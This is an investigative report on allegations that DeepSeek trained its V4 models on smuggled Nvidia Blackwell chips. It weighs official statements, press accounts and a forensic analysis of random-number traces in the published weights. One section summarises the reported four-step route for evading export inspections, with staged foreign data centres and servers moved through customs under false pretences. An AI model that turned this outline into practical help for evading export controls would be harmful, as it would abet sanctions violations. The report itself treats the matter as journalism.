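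In September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued a joint advisory about Chinese distillation (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). They accused six companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling US models "at an industrial scale". Mao said she had not read the specific reports, but urged Washington not to make unfounded accusations and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations the next day (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

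Beijing denied the distillation allegation but avoided the question about Blackwells. The timing suggests that its responses depended on who made each allegation, rather than on whether it was true. In February the ministry said it was unaware of both allegations, one from a private company and the other from an unnamed official. It issued firm denials after the US government accused Chinese companies of distillation in its own name. Washington had not identified the official behind the Blackwell allegation, so Beijing had less need to answer it.

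### Named officials on the record

Huizenga cited the Reuters story when he opened the hearing on 24 February, less than a day after it was published. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he told the subcommittee Reuters had reported that DeepSeek trained its model on "illegally smuggled" Blackwells. He treated smuggling as an established fact, but the official had refused to say how DeepSeek got the chips, and Reuters had written only of a possible violation. Huizenga also promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill he said would ensure that DeepSeek could "never again use the black market" for AI chips.

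The witness was David Peters, the assistant secretary who runs export enforcement at BIS and therefore one of the officials best placed to know. In written testimony, Peters (2026) pointed to recent indictments for AI chip smuggling in Texas and Florida but did not mention DeepSeek. The omission means little, since officials usually submit such statements before a hearing and Peters had probably finished this one before Reuters published. When a member asked directly whether chip smuggling was happening, Peters answered, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," the Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported. This on-the-record admission makes the allegation about DeepSeek more plausible but does not confirm it, because Peters was speaking about smuggling in general.

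Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced similar questions at a Senate hearing, where Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, said she had intelligence that the US was exporting top-quality chips to China. Lutnick told the panel that the US was not selling Blackwells there and that the Chinese government and state-affiliated companies were not buying them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*. His statement could be true even if DeepSeek had Blackwells. DeepSeek is a private company, and a reseller in a third country could have diverted the chips to it without the US selling them to China. The unnamed official who said that DeepSeek had Blackwells also told Reuters that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China."

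On 29 November 2026, nine months after the allegation, Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, said US export controls would be "tightened up" if it was confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). Bloomberg paraphrased the condition rather than quoting it, and Hassett may not have had DeepSeek in mind, so the remark is only weak evidence that the administration still regarded the matter as unconfirmed.

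Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described the remark as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang was again speaking in general terms. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. The statement discusses possible diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, but does not mention DeepSeek.

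## Press reports that DeepSeek used smuggled chips

On 10 December 2025, almost eleven weeks before the official spoke to Reuters, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips. The article cited six unnamed people "with knowledge of the matter". They said smugglers had sent the chips to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, dismantled the servers there and brought the equipment into China in pieces.

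The article came out two days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. It has a staff byline instead of reporters' names, as do other stories in The Information's list of its DeepSeek coverage. The site charges for its articles, so many readers know this one only through summaries in other outlets. The summaries add detail, but they differ on some points, and some contain stronger claims than the article's opening.

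### The alleged route

Put together, the summaries describe four steps:

1. Shell companies bought Nvidia servers and set them up in a data centre abroad.
2. Contractors for the server makers inspected the site and confirmed the installation and the buyer's compliance with export rules.
3. Smugglers took the servers apart and moved them through customs under false pretences.
4. Dealers reassembled the servers at sites in China.

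Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes the shell companies and the contractors, and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes the customs deception and the reassembly. Such a scheme would work only if the inspectors did not come back, since they would find an empty building.

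The outlets differ on where this happened. Bloomberg wrote of "unspecified countries", while The Decoder and Tom's Hardware placed the data centres in Southeast Asia. The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components* refers to "regions such as Southeast Asia", so Southeast Asia may have been only an example. The outlets also differ on who checked the servers. The Decoder wrote that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. No summary names a buyer or a site.

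Tom's Hardware also says that smugglers carried the GPU servers over the border in suitcases. A complete eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so this must refer to server parts.

Smugglers and their customers preferred servers with eight GPUs, such as those built around Nvidia's HGX B200 board, to the bulkier GB200 NVL72 racks. Other reporting supports this. In July 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES summarised a Financial Times investigation that found Chinese vendors openly advertising B200s on social media, with testing and after-sales service. The vendors typically sold the chips in units of eight, at 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) per unit, about 50% above the normal price.

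At those prices, 3,000 B200s would fill 375 servers and cost roughly $160 million to $180 million, about what High-Flyer had spent on its two data centres by 2022. Chinese buyers had tried to get similar numbers of chips before. Qianer Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, an earlier article in The Information, described an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 GPUs, for $120 million. According to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), even 5,000 Blackwells would be less than 2% of the computing power that smugglers took to China through 2025.

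The open market in B200s also means DeepSeek could have bought servers from a dealer inside China without taking part in the operation abroad. Tom's Hardware describes the company as involved in a smuggling ring, but the opening of the original article says only that it was using smuggled chips. According to The Asia Business Daily, the sources said DeepSeek had been acquiring Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Those purchases must have started with older chips, because Nvidia did not announce Blackwell until March 2024.

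### Why DeepSeek would want Blackwells

The sources also said DeepSeek was having trouble with sparse attention, according to The Asia Business Daily. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, instead of all of them. DeepSeek was reportedly finding this harder to apply as its models grew.

The Decoder writes that Blackwell chips have specialised hardware to speed up sparse attention and were reportedly essential for the new model. It does not identify the hardware. It may mean the circuits that let Nvidia's chips skip zeros, but Hopper chips have those too, and skipping zeros is different from choosing which tokens to compare, which is what sparse attention does. Blackwell's greater speed and memory are a more convincing reason for DeepSeek to want the chips.

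Tom's Hardware found a further hint in DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, published on 2 December, in which the company said it planned to use more computing power for pretraining. This supports the idea that DeepSeek needed more chips, but it does not show which chips the company had. More Hopper or Huawei chips would also have provided the extra computing power.

### The figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips

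PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was using 2,000 to 2,300 B100 and B200 chips. The B100 is a lower-power Blackwell chip that Nvidia announced with the B200.

The PhoneArena article appears to date from mid-December 2025, because it says Trump had approved H200 sales "last week", and he did so on 8 December. Some archived copies bear dates in March 2026, which would make the figure look like new evidence published after the official's statement. No separate report from March 2026 appears to contain the figure.

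PhoneArena's figure of 2,000 to 2,300 cannot be traced. PhoneArena attributes it to The Information, but The Information wrote "several thousand" in the opening of its report, which would be an odd description of that range. The figure could appear further down in the report, but then it is strange that Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware, The Decoder and The Asia Business Daily all left it out, along with any mention of the B100. PhoneArena is also careless about hardware elsewhere in its article, calling Huawei's Ascend 910B China's top AI chip one sentence after mentioning the newer 910C.

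Unemployment Labs later estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for the larger V4 model, which is close to PhoneArena's figure, but its full range of 750 to 6,000 is also consistent with "several thousand". PhoneArena's narrower figure has no known source, so "several thousand" is the only usable figure for now.

### Nvidia's reply

In a statement to several outlets, Nvidia said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of phantom data centres built to deceive it and its server-making partners, then taken apart, smuggled and rebuilt elsewhere. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive."

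Nvidia said that it had no evidence of one method of smuggling and found that method implausible. It did not say that DeepSeek had no Blackwells, or that none had reached China in other ways. Headlines turned this narrow statement into a general denial, as in Alleyne (2025), *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*. Gizmodo's *Nvidia: Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are ‘Far-fetched’* made fun of how closely the statement follows the details of the story.

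Nvidia could hardly have said the latter, because, as Alleyne points out, US prosecutors had recently exposed an operation involving more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Five months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had entered China illegally. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). By October 2026, the company was calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

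Nvidia had reasons to play the story down. The US government had just agreed to let it sell H200s to China, and proof of large-scale smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls. It would also have raised questions about what Nvidia and the server makers knew about their customers. But Nvidia would have said much the same if it had seen no such evidence, so its reply is weak evidence of whether the report was right.

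Nvidia announced software that can determine a chip's location at about the time the story broke, according to the broadcaster TaiwanPlus. PhoneArena took the software as a sign that Nvidia was treating the matter more seriously than it let on, but Nvidia must have started work on it before the story broke. Customers also have to opt in, which a smuggler would not do.

### The denial attributed to DeepSeek

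PhoneArena also writes that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on Nvidia H800 and Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The article quotes no statement and names no source.

Other reports from that week contradict it. DeepSeek did not answer The Information's request for comment, according to The Asia Business Daily, and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, according to Bergen in *China’s DeepSeek uses banned Nvidia chips for AI model*. TaiwanPlus also reported that DeepSeek had not responded. DeepSeek could have issued a denial a few days later, but Reuters' February story does not mention one, and a reporter covering the same allegation would normally include it.

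The supposed denial may be a garbled version of older news. In early 2025 the hardware site TechPowerUp quoted a post by Alexander Doria, whom it described as a language model enthusiast. The post said that DeepSeek had trained on H800s but was running inference on the 910C. TweakTown's *DeepSeek R1 was trained on NVIDIA H800 AI GPUs* reported the same about R1. Someone could easily have put both chips into one claim about training, though there is no proof of this.

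In mid-2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* (Tom's Hardware). That reply concerned DeepSeek's existing models and came before the Blackwell report. Without a first-hand source, the December denial should not count as DeepSeek's position.

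### What six anonymous sources add

The number of articles about the allegation is a poor measure of its strength. *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (Chang, 2025) relied on Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware, which relied on The Information. None of these outlets mentions a source of its own for the claim that DeepSeek had Blackwells, so all the coverage from December amounts to a single report.

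Six sources make that report stronger than a story with one, provided they learned of the chips separately. If they all heard about the chips from the same DeepSeek employee, their accounts would add little to that employee's. Each source may also have known only part of the story. A dealer might know that servers had gone to China but not what DeepSeek did with them, while an engineer at DeepSeek might know about the training but not how the servers had arrived. The Information described its sources as people "with knowledge of the matter", which could include a dealer, an engineer, a competitor or a US official. That phrase is looser than "direct knowledge", which the site used for two sources in a January 2026 story about V4's launch.

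The Information's other DeepSeek stories suggest that it had well-informed sources. The January story gave the name V4 and said the model would come out "in the coming weeks", though it took fifteen weeks. On 3 April the site reported that V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips and would probably appear within a few weeks, and it was right about both. In August 2025, citing three people, it had reported that DeepSeek would train some of its models on Huawei chips. The August report is compatible with the Blackwell story, since a company can train small models on one kind of chip and its main model on another. It also suggests that the site was not just looking for evidence that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia.

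The site had also interviewed eight smuggling networks in 2024, some of which copied serial numbers to get past inspections. Gregory Allen of CSIS cited those interviews in testimony to the House science committee. Setting up a whole data centre for inspectors serves the same purpose as copying serial numbers, but takes much more money and effort.

The official who spoke to Reuters in February probably had information from outside the article, because the December summaries mention neither Inner Mongolia nor any plan by DeepSeek to hide the evidence. But US officials had been talking to reporters about DeepSeek's purchases since at least mid-2025, and some of them could have been among the article's six sources, so the official and those six may not be independent of each other.

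### Details that outsiders can check

The report's main claim became testable when DeepSeek published V4's weights in April 2026. Other parts of it are still out of reach.

| Detail in the December reports | Possible check | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwells for its next major model | traces of initialization in the weights | Unemployment Labs matched both V4 models to Blackwell |
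| Smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers | the type of Blackwell | B200 or B300 for V4-Flash, GB200 or GB300 for V4-Pro |
| DeepSeek had several thousand chips | the computing power V4 needed | rough agreement, with wide margins |
| Smugglers dismantled data centres abroad | customs records, serial numbers, site visits | none that links such a site to DeepSeek |

The Information published its claim about Blackwells four months before anyone outside DeepSeek could examine the weights. If the forensic match is correct, the six sources were right about something they could not have worked out from public data. That would make the rest of their account only slightly more credible, since someone can know about DeepSeek's hardware and still repeat a rumour about how it crossed the border.

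The reported preference for eight-GPU servers fits only V4-Flash, the smaller model. Unemployment Labs matched V4-Pro, the larger one, to the chips that Nvidia sells mainly in racks. The sources spoke only of a preference, so this does not refute their account, but it suggests the account was incomplete. DeepSeek may have rented racks abroad for V4-Pro, or smugglers may have moved some into China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack among the equipment at a Chinese data centre, so racks are evidently not too bulky to get there.

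## What DeepSeek released and what it said about its hardware

DeepSeek published a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (49 billion in V4-Pro and 13 billion in V4-Flash). Both can take in a million tokens at once. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) puts the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them, so outsiders could look for traces of the chips used to train them.

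DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compared V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting with three leading US models and two Chinese open-weight ones. V4-Pro had the best scores on two tests of competitive programming. It scored far higher on factual knowledge than the two Chinese models, though lower than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On agent tasks, it was about level with its open-weight rivals. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models. These were the company's own tests, but it doesn't seem to have been boasting. It reported, for example, that V4-Pro scored lower on two software engineering tests than Kimi K2.6, one of the two Chinese models.

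### The hardware in the V3 and V4 reports

DeepSeek's report on V3 had named the chip, the number of chips and the time they took. It gives none of these for V4.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining text (tokens) | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
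| Training chip | Nvidia H800 | not named | not named |
| Number of chips | 2,048 | not given | not given |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | not given | not given |

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also gives the V3 figures for training text and GPU-hours, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* gives the number of chips. Together, these figures imply that training took about 57 days. Outsiders could check whether 2,048 H800s could train V3 on that much text in that time, but DeepSeek's own figures for V4 don't allow the same check.

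The V4 report is generally detailed, listing the learning rates, batch sizes, number of layers and two tricks that kept training stable. The model card has a section on training data but nothing on training hardware, and its only entry on required hardware covers what a user needs to run the model. DeepSeek must have decided to leave out which chips it used.

The report still contains some hints about the hardware. DeepSeek refers to "our GPU cluster" when it describes how V4 generated practice answers during reinforcement learning, and elsewhere to "GPU training schedules". It calls Huawei's chips NPUs (neural processing units), so "GPU" probably means Nvidia's. DeepSeek also says it made the step that works out how to adjust the weights give identical results every time, by giving each streaming multiprocessor (SM), a processor core in an Nvidia GPU, its own storage space for partial sums.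 That step happens only in training, so at least some of the training code was evidently for Nvidia chips. But H800s, H20s and Blackwells all have SMs, and the report does not indicate which of them DeepSeek had or where they were.

DeepSeek's use of 4-bit numbers is another, slightly more specific hint. Late in training, the company adapted V4 so that it could store most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, and it used the 4-bit version to generate the practice answers. Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips lack. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, mostly tested V4-Pro in its original format, but not on the Hopper-generation H200. This is consistent with the allegation but is only weak evidence for it, because a chip can load 4-bit weights and convert them to 8 bits, which Hopper chips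 handle well, before multiplying. DeepSeek says it did this when it adjusted the weights, so that it could keep its existing 8-bit training software. The company may also have chosen the format to suit its customers' chips rather than its own.

### "Validated" on Nvidia and Huawei chips

DeepSeek's statement in the V4 report that it had validated a technique on "both NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs" got more attention than the rest of the report's hardware content. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on the city government's website, pointed out that DeepSeek had never before put the two makers' chips side by side in this way, and called the release a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance".

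The technique is meant to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. The experts of a large mixture-of-experts model are spread across many chips. For every token, the software sends data to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collects the results, and chips can sit idle in the meantime. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups so that the data for the next group can be sent while the chips calculate the results for the current one.

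"Validated" means that DeepSeek ran the technique on both kinds of chip and found that it worked. DeepSeek reports that the technique made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and some jobs that need quick answers up to 1.96 times as fast. Those jobs include generating practice answers for reinforcement learning, the part of training most like ordinary use, because the model's weights do not change while it generates them. DeepSeek gives no speedup for pretraining. The code it released for the technique, called MegaMoE, is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The sentence is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Huawei chips and had written software for them, but it is no evidence that DeepSeek used them to update V4's weights.

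### How unusual the silence is

Many developers disclose as little as DeepSeek did. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The study used software to search each model's card, paper and code for signs of the training chips. The search found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. Closed models may be no better, as Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of them.

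The comparison is loose, however, because a list of 4,000 popular models must include many small ones from developers who write little documentation, and few of them come with a report as long as V4's. The audit also counted a mention of CUDA as a strong sign of Nvidia hardware, so by its standard the V4 report might count as disclosing its hardware. DeepSeek's own record is a better guide. It named its chips for V3 but not for V4, after a US official had accused it of using banned ones.

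*DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, a Reuters report by Baptista, Wang and Pan (2026), said that DeepSeek had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had never said whether they were subject to export bans. This silence is only slight evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells. A company with smuggled Blackwells would certainly keep quiet about them, but so might one that had rented Blackwells legally in Malaysia or trained on old H800s, because Beijing wanted Chinese developers to move to domestic chips.

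DeepSeek's silence about its training hardware is better evidence against the idea that V4 was trained mostly on Huawei chips, because DeepSeek would have had good political reasons to announce that. Ríos and colleagues found only one notable developer that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek's Chinese rival Zhipu AI.

### What Huawei's chips did

News coverage of V4 conflated three claims: that it runs on Huawei chips, that researchers later trained it further on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek originally trained it on them. Only the last could contradict what the US official said.

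V4 runs on Huawei chips. Within hours of the release, Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend supernodes, which are large clusters built to work as one machine, supported the model. Shan and colleagues analysed V4's performance on one of the newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, and described the model as designed partly for inference on Ascend. DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the price of V4-Pro, up to 12 times that of V4-Flash, and expected the price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes became widely available later in the year, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek could face this shortage and still own several thousand Blackwells, since that number would meet little of the demand from its many users.

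Researchers have also trained V4 further on Huawei chips, but they started from the finished weights. A group including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust every weight in V4-Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The Shenzhen city government announced the work, and Tom's Hardware criticized the announcement for including no benchmarks or measure of the cluster's efficiency.

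A July 2026 paper from the same institute, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), fills some of these gaps and probably describes the same project. The team wanted to improve V4 at operations research, which covers planning problems such as scheduling and transport. With the publicly available software, V4-Pro's training used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical computing power, and the chips spent about half their working time exchanging data. The team changed how the model was split across the chips and rewrote the slowest code, which raised utilization to 34.22%. V4-Pro's average score on the planning tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

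This was an achievement for Huawei's chips, and it makes training a large model on them more believable. It is not evidence about which chips DeepSeek used, because V4 was already finished. The job was also much smaller than pretraining. One of its two stages used only about 10,000 examples, whereas V4-Pro's pretraining text was 33 trillion tokens long. By a common rule of thumb for training compute, 1,000 of these chips would need more than a year for that pretraining, even at the improved efficiency.

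The evidence that DeepSeek itself trained V4 on Huawei chips comes from Huawei. Baptista and colleagues reported that Huawei said its chips were used in some of V4's training, and The Daily Star, citing Reuters, narrowed this to part of the training of V4-Flash. That part could be most of V4-Flash's pretraining or a few days at the end. DeepSeek did not disclose its processors, according to The Standard's launch report, and Quartz (2026) noted that outsiders did not know how the work was divided between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

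Huawei had a strong incentive to claim a role in training V4-Pro, because the flagship model would have advertised its chips best. It reportedly claimed only a part in training V4-Flash, which suggests that V4-Pro was trained mainly on other chips. DeepSeek's earlier difficulties with Huawei's Ascend chips fit this too. According to reports in August 2025, DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on them for a model called R2, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The chips were unstable, the links between them were slow and Huawei's software had gaps, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek would train some models on Huawei chips, which would fit a role in V4-Flash.

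Huawei's claim does not contradict the official's either, because DeepSeek could have pretrained V4-Flash on Blackwells, copied the weights to a Huawei cluster and finished training it there.

Some outlets claimed much more than Huawei did. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 "sidesteps that supply chain entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips". If that were true, the US allegation would be false, but neither the V4 report nor Huawei's statement supports the claim. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, but in the Reuters coverage only Huawei said so, and Fortune may have confused the two companies. The English-language press could also have missed a statement in Chinese, since Ríos and colleagues note that some developers disclose hardware details only in Chinese announcements. They found no such details in DeepSeek's model cards or technical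 reports.

### The break with Nvidia

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's close work with DeepSeek. He cited documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia, which showed that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia credited R1's performance on the H800 to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" and had proposed offering DeepSeek to businesses as a ready-made product for Nvidia chips.

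Moolenaar described Nvidia helping DeepSeek with H800s, not Blackwells. If anything, his letter supports DeepSeek's account of its earlier models, because Nvidia's engineers are unlikely to have spent so much effort on a chip that DeepSeek was only pretending to use.

Four weeks later, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4, but not Nvidia or AMD, according to The Standard. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter. AI developers normally give the big chipmakers an early copy so that their models run well on the most common hardware. Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek had left out Nvidia and AMD.

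Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government effort to put US hardware at a disadvantage in China. Moolenaar's letter may also have made further cooperation awkward for both companies. The early copy would have gone to engineers who wanted to run V4 and didn't need to know how DeepSeek had trained it, so the decision is weak evidence that DeepSeek was hiding Blackwells from Nvidia.

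Nvidia lost little from this. Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, could run V4 on its chips from the day of release, and Nvidia soon advertised V4-Pro's speed on its GB200 racks. Shan and colleagues found that most of the published set-ups for the B200 and B300 worked straight away. But for more than a week, Nvidia's own serving program could produce nonsense with V4-Pro, because its engineers had removed an error check without fixing the underlying problem.

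AMD took longer to get V4 running well. On the first day, its MI355X chip produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, which is slower than most people read, and its engineers needed about a month to make it more than 100 times as fast. V4's quick start on Blackwells and Ascends is not evidence that DeepSeek trained it on either chip.

### The official's predictions

The US official had made three predictions that V4's release could test. The release date that Reuters reported was off by about seven weeks.

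The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of its use of American chips. Consistent with that, DeepSeek did not name its training chips in the report or the model card. But it left in references to the GPU cluster, the SMs and the CUDA code, and it named Nvidia as the maker of chips on which it had tested a technique. If DeepSeek was trying to hide all use of American chips, it was very careless. The prediction fits the evidence better if the official meant only that DeepSeek would hide which Nvidia chips it had. Even then, the company either did not know about the traces in the weights that Unemployment Labs later matched to Blackwell, or did not bother to remove them.

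The official's remaining prediction was that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained V4 on Huawei's chips. Apart from Fortune's doubtful sentence, there is no sign that it did. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of the smaller model's training, and DeepSeek did not repeat that claim in its report. The official may still have been right about DeepSeek's plan. The press had reported the prediction two months before V4 came out, which would have given DeepSeek good reason to drop any such claim.

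This failed prediction matters more than the wrong date, because the description of DeepSeek's plans for its public statements was the clearest sign in the official's account that the US government had a source inside the company. Such a source now seems less likely, so the claim about Blackwells depends more on other evidence.

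## Traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights of DeepSeek V4

Outsiders can download V4, though they cannot inspect the US government's intelligence or question The Information's sources. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a study of the weights of V4 and other open-weight models. He concluded that Blackwell chips had generated the starting values of both V4 models' weights.

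The method relies on a side effect of how GPUs generate random numbers. Where each number ends up in the model depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and training does not completely erase this arrangement.

### How a seed becomes a set of starting weights

The random numbers in a new model come from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that computes them from a starting value called the seed. The numbers look random, but the same seed always gives the same series. Engineers want this because it lets them exactly repeat a run when they are looking for a fault.

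Many developers train their models with PyTorch, a free software library. PyTorch uses Philox to generate random numbers on GPUs, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), which explains the study for general readers. Philox can calculate any part of its series without working through everything before it, so a GPU can divide the job among many threads, which are small streams of instructions that run in parallel.

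A model's weights are arranged in large tables. To fill one, PyTorch gives each thread its own list of random numbers, which depends only on the seed and the thread's index. Each thread writes the first number on its list into the table, with the first thread filling the first position, the second thread the second position, and so on. When every thread has written one number, the first thread fills the next empty position and the cycle repeats.

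Suppose one chip has four threads, A to D, and another has five, A to E. A1 is the first number on thread A's list, A2 the second. With the same seed, the two chips fill a table of ten weights like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 |
| Five threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |

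The chips fill the first four positions with the same numbers. None of the later positions match, although most of the same numbers appear in different positions. Anyone who knew the seed and could see the finished table could tell which chip had filled it.

### From threads to chips

Owen writes that, for a large enough table, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each streaming multiprocessor (SM). That is the most an SM on a Hopper or data-centre Blackwell chip can hold at once. The total number of threads therefore depends on the number of SMs, which is fixed for each product. The table below shows which thread would fill the millionth position on each type of chip.

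| Chips | SMs | Threads | Source of the millionth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | thread 188,992, fourth number |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | thread 90,688, fourth number |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | thread 66,112, fourth number |

On a Hopper chip, for example, three full cycles fill 811,008 positions. The millionth position comes 188,992 places later, so thread 188,992 fills it with the fourth number on its list.

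All three chip types put the same values in the first 270,336 positions. After that, Hopper and Blackwell never put the same number from the same thread in the same position, so they share only 0.27% of a table of 100 million weights. The two Blackwell types start to differ at position 303,105. A difference of four SMs is therefore easy to detect in a large table, but all three types would fill a small table identically.

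This method cannot distinguish between chips with the same number of SMs. A match with 148 SMs could mean a B200 or a B300, and a match with 132 could mean an H800 or an H100. The H20 has 41% fewer cores than the H100, which works out to 78 SMs, so its arrangement would match neither Blackwell nor the other Hopper chips.

### What training leaves behind

Training changes most of the weights many times, but some keep their starting values almost exactly. Owen gives the example of weights reserved for words that never appeared in the training data. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the training software adjusts a row mainly when its token appears in the text. Developers often include spare tokens for later use, and if a token never appears, its row can stay unchanged through months of training.

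The other weights keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to the study, as quoted by Owen. A finished weight is its starting value plus the small changes made during training. Together, these changes may be much larger than the starting value, but they don't cancel it completely.

A faint relationship is enough because there are so many weights. The correlation between a table of *n* weights and an unrelated list of random numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. A correlation of 0.005 would be far too small to see on a graph, but it would be 50 times the typical chance deviation, which statisticians call a 50-sigma result.

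### The search

DePue did not know the seeds that the developers had used, so the seed and the thread count had to come from a search. The procedure, as Owen describes it, was roughly this:

1. Choose a candidate seed and thread count, and calculate the starting weights they would have produced.
2. Measure how well these agree with the traces in the published weights.
3. Repeat this for other candidates and keep the best one.
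4. Test that candidate, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some wrong ones will look good by luck. The last step guards against this by testing candidates on new weights, where a lucky one would have no advantage. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best result expected from chance is about 8 sigma. Standard formulas for the normal distribution give about 7.3, so the estimate is slightly conservative.

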